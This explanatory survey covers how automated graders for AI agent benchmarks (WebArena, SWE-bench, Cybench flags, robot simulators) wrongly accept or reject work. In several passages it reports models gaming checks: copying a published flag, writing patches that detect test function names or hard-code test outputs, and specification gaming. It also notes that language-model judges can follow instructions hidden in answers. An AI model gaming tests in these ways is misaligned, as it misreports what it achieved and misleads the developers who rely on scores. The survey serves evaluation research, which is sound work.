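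The false-reject rate is higher than 10%. If every run the grader accepted was a real success, the agents succeeded 239 times and the grader rejected 47 of those successes, about one in five. The comparable figure for ordinary mathematics was about one in ten. String matching did not cause all 47 rejections. In some runs the agent changed the website correctly but the final check did not detect the change, and in others the agent reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the grader did not accept.

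These errors can also mislead a developer comparing two versions of an agent. One configuration passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 actions per task but only 43 with a limit of 25, so on the raw scores the extra actions appeared to hurt. After the human review, the totals were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent loss came from the grader.

Sometimes the comparison works as designed but the reference answer is wrong, which better string matching can't fix. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports, drawing on earlier reviews, that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task tells the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under 20 dollars. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that found and bought a product with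 a 100% rating was marked as failing.

### Re-auditing the tasks

The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), which revised the whole benchmark. It reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not match their tasks. It also replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer, so the grader compares numbers as numbers and dates as dates.

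Agents must now reply in a fixed format. The documentation for ServiceNow's released *WebArena-Verified* software lists separate fields for the kind of work the agent did, whether it succeeded, and any data it retrieved. An agent that could not finish gives an error code, such as "not found". Listing 1,000 numbers should no longer work, because the grader compares the data field with the reference answer instead of searching a paragraph for that answer. An agent can still make a single guess, such as "yes".

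The agent must also follow the answer format, so it fails if it puts the right answer in the wrong field. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely struggle to produce the format. That seems reasonable, though the maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard also thought their answer format was a fair requirement until they measured how much it lowered scores.

A subtler problem affects tasks that change something on a website. The 2025 paper promises to verify the state of the website's underlying system, but the released software uses a recording of the browser's network traffic, and for some tasks it looks for a specific request. That request is another surface token. It usually accompanies the change, but an agent can make the same change without sending it. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports this problem with an agent that calls a website's programming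 interface directly instead of clicking through pages. The paper kept the revised task instructions but used WebArena's original checks of answers and page state wherever it could, because those checks do not depend on how the agent makes the change.

Not all researchers have switched to the new version, either. In October 2026, *Web$hell* used the revised benchmark but left out 23 tasks because it could not download the encyclopedia they needed. *Secure-CUA*, from the same month, used the original instructions and graders unchanged on 400 tasks. Anyone comparing two "WebArena" scores therefore needs to check which version each refers to.

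### Replacing string rules with a vote

Andreux and colleagues, who built the Surfer 2 agent at the company H, kept WebArena's checks of URLs and page contents but replaced the string rules with five GPT-4.1 judges. An answer passes if at least three judges accept it. The judges can allow harmless differences in wording that exact match would reject, and can reject a wrong answer that happens to contain the reference answer.

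The value of the vote depends on how independent the judges' errors are. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But these are five calls to the same model about the same answer, so they are likely to share any systematic error. The vote mainly removes random variation between calls. Andreux and colleagues themselves put the error rate of grading by language models at 5–10%, and such judges can also follow instructions hidden in an answer.

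Using a judge also doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 tasks by hand, including one where the expected number of orders was 24 and the true number was 21. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks.

Both scores use the new judges. Without a score under the original string rules, we can't tell how much the judges helped Surfer 2, or compare it fairly with agents graded the old way. The company was also grading its own agent. The changes look sensible, but a small lead over a rival graded by the original rules would be weak evidence that Surfer 2 is the better agent.

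### Secret flags

Security exercises often use the same string comparison with much better results. The designer puts a secret string, called a *flag*, somewhere the solver should be able to read only after completing the task. If the task is to break into a server, the flag might be in a file that only the administrator can open. The solver submits the flag, and the grader compares it with a stored copy.

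An agent can answer "yes" without looking at a website, so that answer is weak evidence that it did the task. A flag is strong evidence if it is too hard to guess and the agent can read it only by completing the task. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes the first condition, that the answer to a substring check be complex enough to prevent guessing.

A flag of 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A reply as long as the list of numbers has room for about 230 guesses, so its chance of including the right one is roughly 1 in 80 quadrillion. Even a must-include rule would be safe for such a flag. Negation wouldn't matter either, because a solver who writes "the flag is not" followed by the correct flag must have found it somewhere.

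In some ordinary web tasks, the answer is hard to guess. An agent that correctly reports a customer's name and email address, for example, has probably found the right record. But an agent asked how many orders a shop received could guess the answer, because it is a small number.

The second condition, that only a solver can read the string, is easier to break. In WebArena's original setup, the agent's browser could open the local files that held the reference answers, so making the answers hard to guess would not have protected them. Publication also breaks this condition, because people who solve security puzzles often post walkthroughs that include the flag. GPT-5 took its Cybench answer from one of these. The flag was still hard to guess, but anyone could find it with a search engine, so submitting it no longer showed that the solver had done the task. A designer can make the published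 flag useless by generating a new one for each run, although the walkthrough still explains how to solve the puzzle.

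## Does passing the tests mean that the program works?

Tests run the program, so they check some of the behaviour that a coding task requires. That brings them closer to the intended outcome than most string comparisons. But tests cover only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass, and they sometimes check details that the task didn't specify, so a correct program can fail.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

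SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, usually a bug report, which the project's developers resolved by changing the code. Their change is called the *gold patch*. SWE-bench reuses the tests that the developers submitted with it. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch, and must produce its own patch.

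OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench Verified task has two sets of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

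The gold patch only helps to sort the tests into the two sets, and the grader doesn't compare a model's patch with it. This is sensible, because programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code.

Most published scores use a smaller set of tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and OpenAI kept 500.

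### What the tests leave out

Passing a set of tests shows that a program behaves as expected on the inputs tested. The designer takes this as a sign that the program will also work on other inputs. Researchers who study automatic bug fixing therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes its tests, and *correct* only if it does what the software is supposed to do.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removed values from both x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails whenever only x has missing values, which is an ordinary case.

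HumanEval and MBPP, two earlier benchmarks that ask for single short functions, had the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 project EvalPlus exposed it by adding about 80 times as many tests.

SWE-bench can also miss errors because it runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue, and a patch can break code that other files test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the rest of the projects' existing tests on patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed these tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

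The software also sometimes misread the log of test results. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, and the software recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. *UTBoost* found mistakes of this kind in the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed.

### How many accepted patches are wrong?

Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff to find errors that the developers' tests miss. It uses a language model to write tests that pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of accepted patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this sample, they estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches are wrong, and that this inflates the agents' scores by about six points.

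One of the wrong patches removed a symptom and left the bug in place. The algebra library SymPy was raising an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point in a particular mode, even though there were none. The agent switched off the check in that mode. This removed the false error, but SymPy would now also accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

Even a small number of wrong passes can reorder a leaderboard. *UTBoost* used a language model to write extra tests and also corrected the log reader. Together, these changes exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes, 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. The top five Verified scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, but first and second place (55.0% and 54.2%) became a tie at 53.6%.

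Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined accepted patches one at a time. They begin with a simple picture of what can go wrong:

behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the task requires ⊆ behaviour of the gold patch

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A wrong patch passes if it fails only at something the task requires but the tests don't check. The gold patch also does things the task doesn't require, such as wording an error message a certain way, and a fair test should ignore them.

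TestJack takes its requirements from the task description and uses the gold patch only to check its tests. A language model lists the requirements and writes a test for each one that the agent's patch may violate. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the agent's patch fails it. Another model then checks whether the task required the tested behaviour.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 successful attempts by recent models on five benchmarks:

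| Benchmark | Accepted attempts | Found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the wrong patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the share is 7.6%, fairly close to the 11.0% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for older agents. Probably about one in ten accepted patches on this benchmark is wrong.

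That sounds modest partly because strong models produce few wrong solutions for the tests to miss. TestJack's 1,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified included 195 that failed the tests and 61 that passed despite being wrong. If the 195 were all wrong too, the tests missed almost a quarter of the 256 wrong solutions.

The DeepSWE result is surprising because the benchmark's designers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Some of the accepted patches are plainly bad. In one task involving compressed snapshots, a test checked only that one piece of data was shorter than another. An agent's patch passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which left a file that can't be decompressed.

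However, another audit of DeepSWE, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), found that only 12 of 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models were wrong (0.9%). The two audits used different attempts, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. In Rajan's, 542 of the patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on something the instructions specified. Two models screened those differences and agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong. A stricter review then confirmed 12 of these, dismissed 20 and was inconclusive on 15.

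So Rajan found differences about as often as TestJack found faults, which suggests the dispute is mostly about which differences count as faults. Both audits use language models to decide this. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound, and TestJack's reviewer may be too strict. Until people check a sample of the disputed patches, neither number is a reliable estimate for DeepSWE.

### Writing wrong patches on purpose

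Rajan also tested whether a model could deliberately get past SWE-bench's tests, using 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The model received the text of the issue and its fail-to-pass tests. Rajan also let it see the gold patch's first 30 lines, but warned it not to copy that fix. The model then proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. A model taking the benchmark normally sees neither the tests nor any of the gold patch.

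When a patch passed, Rajan first compared its text with the gold patch. If the texts differed, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran that program with each patch in place. A task counted as *hackable* if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28, 29 and 28 tasks were hackable in three runs, an average of 57.8%.

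Some of the exploits are blatant. One task was to stop Astropy from automatically converting certain arrays. The exploit checks the names of the running functions and skips the conversion only when it finds one of two test functions. In another task, Django mishandled binary data stored in a Python memoryview object. The exploit returns the word "memoryview" whatever the object contains, because the test checks for that value.

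The comparison with the gold patch matters because a model trying to write a wrong patch may produce the correct fix. When Rajan withheld the gold patch from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the developers' own fix. If a bug has a one-line fix, that fix may be the shortest way to pass the tests. The model may also have memorised it in training. Without the comparison, Sonnet 4's result would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%, because three of its "hacked" tasks passed only with the correct fix.

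But a patch that differs from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong. The share of tasks where the patch differed on an input that the issue mentioned was only 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 and 8.2% for Sonnet 4. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's patches and judged that eight tasks (16.3%) had a genuine hack. Hiding the gold patch from Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rate from 57.8% to 32.0%. These figures depend on the attacker, what it can see and how strictly one defines an exploit, as well as on the benchmark.

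They also don't show how often models special-case the tests without being told to. Rajan examined the published scores of 134 systems and found that their pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap arose because a task must be passable before anyone can hack it. When Rajan accounted for this using all three attack runs, only a modest association remained.

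### Wrong fixes in training data

Developers also use tests to choose training examples. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of agents at work, which its developers had used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They chose each record because its patch passed the tests.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes, taking one per task and leaving out exact copies. On a case that the issue described, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the correct fix. A language model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 harmless because they differed only in things like formatting or the order of results, and it could not decide on 18. When a second model also reviewed them, the share of wrong fixes was 6.4% if both models had to agree and 10.5% if either verdict was enough. No person labelled any of the cases.

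One of the wrong fixes checked for the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Others were incomplete or removed something important, such as a login service's requirement for a secure connection. But in 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

Rajan found a similar share, 5.4%, in a second public training set, R2E-Gym. In a sample from a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong. A few per cent of the examples in such training sets therefore seem to present a wrong fix as a success. Rajan did not measure how this affects the models trained on them.

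### Tests that reject correct fixes

Project developers write tests to check the change they have just made, and some of those tests fail any other solution. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that reviewers screening tasks to create SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

The screening didn't remove every flawed task. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

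OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that "reject functionally correct submissions". In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention, and in 18.8% they check for additional features that it doesn't ask for. The other 5.1% have miscellaneous problems, which OpenAI doesn't describe. Some later accounts misread the 59.4% figure as meaning that the tests accept wrong fixes.

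A task from the code-checking tool Pylint illustrates the first fault. The issue is a request for type hints in Pylint's diagrams. The developers happened to write a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior.

The tests for a SymPy task cover three bugs because the developers fixed all three in one change, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

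Yao and colleagues start from the assumption that tests check only what the task requires. In these cases, the tests check more than that, so a correct patch can fail them.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an honest solver could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further progress.

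The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have learned them in training. An overly strict test can then pass that model and fail a good programmer who hasn't seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added that setting around version 4.1.

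OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) withdrew that recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Among these, software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks), while a team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% are broken.

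This figure combines errors in both directions. Some tests require unstated details, and some descriptions omit or misstate what the tests check, so good work can fail. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks making up 8% to 14% of the benchmark, depending on which count of broken tasks is right. On either count, that is more than the share of tasks with weak tests, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose requirements were missing or misleading, by guessing well or remembering the original code.

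A repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, has since appeared, although Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from it.

### Stricter tests can add false rejects

The obvious remedy for weak tests is to add more, which *SWE-ABS* did for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model first wrote tests for code near the gold patch that the original tests had not run. It then wrote *mutants*, altered versions of the gold patch with subtle faults, and added tests to catch any mutant that still passed.

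The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that SWE-bench had accepted from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent fell to fifth place.

But the model had seen the gold patch when it wrote the tests, and some tests copied the patch's quirks. One task concerned pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it tried to display binary data. The developers fixed the crash with a function that also shortens the displayed text, and they set its limit to 42 characters instead of the default 240. The issue doesn't mention a limit, but one of the new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but displayed 50 characters would have failed.

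The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found faults of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with a bad test. They did not measure the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total.

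Even that figure may be too high. The researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but they had no category for patches that were correct after all. Their main example of a wrong patch is also debatable. The patch fails if a database password is a number instead of text, but they don't mention such passwords in their summary of the issue.

Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS method on three other benchmarks, and only 50.4% of its rejections matched TestJack's patch-by-patch audit. TestJack is a rival method and an imperfect standard, but the disagreement is large enough that the 19.8% is better read as a high estimate of wrong passes on SWE-bench Verified than as a measurement.

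Loosening a test doesn't have to make it useless. *SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of bugs that reveal private information. One of the developers' tests required the program to replace a password with exactly three asterisks, so it would have failed a patch that used four or removed the password. The researchers read every fail-to-pass test and rewrote those that depended on such details. The revised test checks that the username and password no longer appear, however the patch hides them. It still covers only the part of the program that it runs, so the password could leak somewhere else.

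## Does a game or simulator know when the goal has been reached?

Software tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A simulator seems to offer a safer check because it stores the position and motion of every object. If the goal is to put a cube on a target, a grader can look up where the cube is.

The grader checks whether the goal has been reached using a *success predicate*, a true-or-false condition on the state of the game or simulator. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, evaluates such a condition as the robot moves and reports the share of attempts that satisfy it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and explains that these predicates work only in simulation because they need exact object positions, which a physics engine provides but a camera can only estimate. Because the check takes little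 computation, developers also use it to filter training data and as a reward in reinforcement learning. But researchers report its error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

### Choosing the variables

Even with a perfect record of the state, someone has to decide which parts of it count. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, write this choice as a list q of ones and zeros, with a one for each variable that matters. If s is the state the robot reaches and g is a reference state, the attempt succeeds when

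(1/n) Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of variables that count and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the state has four variables: the cube's two horizontal coordinates, its height, and the gripper's height. The robot puts the cube exactly on the target but leaves its gripper 20 cm higher than in the reference state. If all four variables count, the left side is 0.2²/4 = 0.01, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.0004, so the attempt fails. If only the cube's three variables count, the left side is zero and the attempt succeeds. If only the two horizontal coordinates count, a robot still holding the cube above the target also succeeds.

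Checking too many variables therefore causes false rejects, and checking too few causes false accepts. The choice of variables also affects training. When Vélez García and colleagues trained simulated robots to match the entire reference state, the robots met the benchmark's goals in 24.5% of object-handling attempts. Training on only the variables in the official predicate raised this to 60.6%.

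### A boat race with no finish

Many games award points along the way, and an agent can collect them without reaching the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but according to DeepMind (2020), the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

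A boat that follows the course hits blocks, so hits look like a sign of progress. DeepMind notes that intermediate rewards, such as rewards for these hits, can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the reward equals the change in some measure of progress. With such a reward, a boat that circles back to where it started loses whatever it gained on the way and earns nothing overall.

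Researchers call this kind of behaviour *specification gaming*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found it in newer models from all the frontier AI companies.

Language models can now write whole games, which adds the risk that the game's own rules are faulty. Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameGen-Verifier* that a generated game can look right while its scoring or collisions are wrong. An agent that tests the game by playing may never reach the faulty part. Their software instead puts the game directly into a chosen state, such as a late stage of a boss fight, performs a few actions and checks the result. On 100 games, its verdicts agreed with human judgments up to 92.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an agent that played the games.

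### Testing states that experts never reach

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test the graders of simulated robot tasks. Benchmark designers often validate a success predicate by confirming that it accepts an expert demonstration. This shows that the predicate accepts one good way of doing the task, but not how it will judge a trained robot that stops halfway or does the task differently.

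A tool called SimAudit examined 142 tasks from the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed robots), RoboCasa365 (kitchens), and RoboDojo. For each task, a language model first described what the instruction requires and then, separately, what the checker's code accepts. It used the differences to propose four states per task that the checker might misjudge (568 in all) and predicted the checker's verdict on each. It then wrote short programs to produce those states in the unmodified simulator, using real robot motions where possible.

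The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. That alone did not prove a defect, so a second model looked at images of each scene, without seeing the code, and judged whether the verdict was wrong. It rejected about two thirds of the cases. A robot could not have reached many of the rejected states, because the program had moved an object directly into place.

After removing duplicates, the researchers were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were false accepts, which they call phantom successes, and 21 were false rejects, or silent failures. Two people independently checked all 61 and agreed with every one. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. The reported defects therefore seem real, but with only four guesses per task, the audit may well have missed others.

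Song and colleagues assign each defect one of five causes:

| Cause | What the checker does | Example | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Omits something the instruction requires | Accepts a bottle that the robot lifts but never shakes | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | Adds something the instruction doesn't mention | Rejects a figure 8 after a half turn, though it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
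| Proxy signal | Reads an indirect sign of the physical state | Treats the command to open the gripper as a release | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | Accepts too large a region | Counts a straw across the rim of a cup as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | Gives its verdict before objects settle | Accepts a stack of blocks that is about to fall | 3 | 0 |

Whether the simulator's errors favor the robot depends on the benchmark. RoboCasa365 had 17 false accepts and one false reject, and RoboTwin had 20 false accepts and 11 false rejects, but RoboDojo had three false accepts and nine false rejects.

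### The bottle and the mouse

In RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task, the checker reports success when the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table. Nothing in the code tests for shaking. An expert that lifts the bottle and then shakes it also passes, so a demonstration can't reveal the fault.

In another task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The checker reports success if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper was "open". It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand. SimAudit had the robot pick up a computer mouse and hold it above the stand, then sent the "open" command. One step of the physics simulation later, before the fingers had moved, the checker reported success. The episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

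Whether this early verdict matters depends on what the robot would have done next. SimAudit found ten RoboTwin defects in which the checker reported success while the robot was still holding the object. When the researchers let those ten simulations continue, the object ended up in the right place every time. Giving credit slightly early is harmless if the robot is already letting go, but a robot that would have stopped without releasing the object gets the same credit, and the recorded episodes are identical.

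Relying on commands also causes false rejects. RoboTwin counts a gripper as open only if the commanded value is above 0.8. In one test, the robot had put a cup on its coaster and moved its arm away, but the checker kept reporting failure because the last commanded value was 0.7.

### Repairing the checkers

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in three steps. They started with the measurements, because a condition can't be more reliable than the quantity it tests. The repaired code reads forces instead of commands. It treats an object as held while the gripper presses on it and as released when the force is gone, so the mouse above the stand now fails the check.

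They then matched the conditions to the instruction by adding any that were missing, such as shaking the bottle, and removing any the instruction didn't ask for. One task, for example, only tells the robot to pick up two bottles, but the original checker also required both to be at the centre of the table.

The last change required the conditions to hold for one second. In one test, three stacked blocks were each slightly off-centre, with each pair within tolerance. The errors added up, and the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds of passing the original check.

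The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes, which is good evidence that the repairs did not make the tasks too strict for the intended solution. The researchers also used the 61 defective states as tests, but the repairs were written to fix those cases, so they provide little evidence about other mistakes the new checkers might make.

### What happened to the robots' scores

SimAudit constructed its states on purpose, so the number of defects doesn't show how often robots benefit from them. To measure this, Song and colleagues ran published *policies* (trained models that control a robot) and scored each attempt with both the original and repaired checkers.

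| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Verdicts changed, by policy | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 3.1–5.6% | −3.9 to −2.7 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0–6.1% | −3.8 to 0 |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | 0.9–9.1% | +0.9 to +9.1 |

The largest change, 9.1%, is for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo. VPP made ten attempts at each of 11 tasks, so the figure represents ten attempts out of 110. All 11 tasks already had a known defect, so the share would be smaller over the whole benchmark. The RoboTwin range is a better guide to the effect on a published score because it covers every task.

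The repairs left the ranking of the policies unchanged on all three benchmarks but changed some of the gaps between them. On RoboDojo, the leading policy's advantage over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, a difference of a single attempt.

Although the rankings were stable, results on some individual tasks changed greatly after the checkers were repaired. In "click bell", the original checker relied on the simulator's list of contact points, which can include a contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm. After the repair, the success rate of the X-VLA policy fell from 95% to 20%. Another policy, π0.5, lost all its successes because its gripper had stopped above the bell each time, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. In a task where the robot moves a stapler onto a pad, Evo-1 had no successes under the original checker, which rejected staplers that were a few degrees off a required angle.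 After the repair, it succeeded in most attempts.

Of the 175 undeserved passes that the repairs removed on RoboTwin, 92 were for pressing without touching. Another 50 were for successes that did not last, although SimAudit had found only one defect of that kind in the benchmark. Repairs to grasp checks based on the gripper command removed only 15, probably because in the early-release cases most robots did go on to let go of the object, and the repaired checker then accepted the attempt. The number of defects of each kind is therefore a poor guide to how many undeserved passes that kind causes.

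The rankings held partly because the two policies gained similar amounts, 3.1 and 3.9 points. If the repaired verdicts are right, the original checkers passed about 31% of LingBot-VA's failures and only about 8% of π0.5's, but LingBot-VA fails much less often. Perhaps a strong policy's failures are more often near misses, which a loose check tends to accept.

### A correct check with the wrong instruction

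A large score jump after a benchmark repair can have causes other than a bad success predicate. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven robot benchmarks, including LIBERO and two of its variants, and identified 22 bugs and four design limitations. They wanted to know why policies sped up by approximating some of their calculations sometimes scored higher than the originals.

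Their largest correction raised a policy's score on one part of LIBERO-PRO from 0.4% to 53.2% by fixing the instructions. LIBERO-PRO changes LIBERO's tasks to test whether a policy can adapt, but its software took the instruction from an old file name. In one task, the policy received "turn on the stove" while the checker required the stove to be off. The checker correctly reported that the robot had not done the revised task, but the robot had been given the wrong instruction.

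The repair moved the original policy from last place to first, as Chen and colleagues say, but the change in rank is not very informative. The three faster versions also rose from about 0.5% to between 52.2% and 52.8%, so the ranking depends on differences of a percentage point or less.

The researchers did find faulty checks elsewhere. RoboTwin's "place shoe" instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. Dropping that requirement raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74%, but raised one faster version's only from 68% to 69%. In another task, the robot must pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. One faster version knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the region the checker accepts. They added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle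 entered. This excludes the rolling bottle, but the gripper's position is only indirect evidence that the robot carried the bottle there.

A simulator can mark a task as complete before the robot moves. In a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware between counters, the software sometimes assigned the same counter as both the start and the destination. When Chen and colleagues excluded those cases, π0.5's score dropped from 20% to 0%.

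Even a sensible success condition needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide which policy scores higher. One scanning task was scored with two alignment tolerances, neither of which is specified in the instruction. At 25 mm, the original policy scored 31% and a faster version scored 36%. At 50 mm, the original scored 58% and the faster version scored 50%.

The simulated world can also be wrong, even if the grader reads its state exactly. RoboTwin gave a hammer a mass of 1 gram. At a realistic 600 grams, the original policy's success rate fell from 79% to 27%. Training with a nearly weightless hammer may explain part of the drop, since retraining with a realistic mass improved the policy's score on a different task.

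### When the robot thinks it has finished

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) also study these errors by examining how a system failed. They connected Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to simulated robots through standard robot software. The agent wrote its own control programs. It had no demonstrations and could not see the success predicates, so it had to work out from the instruction when a task was done.

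The researchers analysed 413 failed episodes. In 79, the agent had completed the task as it understood it, but the predicate required something the instruction didn't state. In another 19, the predicate contradicted the instruction. Together these are 24% of the failures, the "about a quarter" that Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite in their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Such mismatches accounted for 59 of 104 failures on LIBERO-PRO but only 38 of 302 on RoboCasa365, where the robot more often ran out of time or met a physical limit.

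In one contradictory task, the instruction was to put the left moka pot on the stove. The agent put it 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner, but the predicate checked the other pot. This happened in nine episodes. In eight others, the goal was to put a 100 mm wide mug into a 55 mm wide slot.

The unstated requirements are less clear-cut. In 14 episodes, the agent opened a drawer between 62 and 136 mm out of a possible 160 mm, but the predicate required more than 140 mm. A drawer open 136 mm is open by any ordinary standard, though whether 62 mm counts is debatable. In some other cases, the agent thought a drawer was shut or a lid was in place when it wasn't quite, and the predicate was arguably right.

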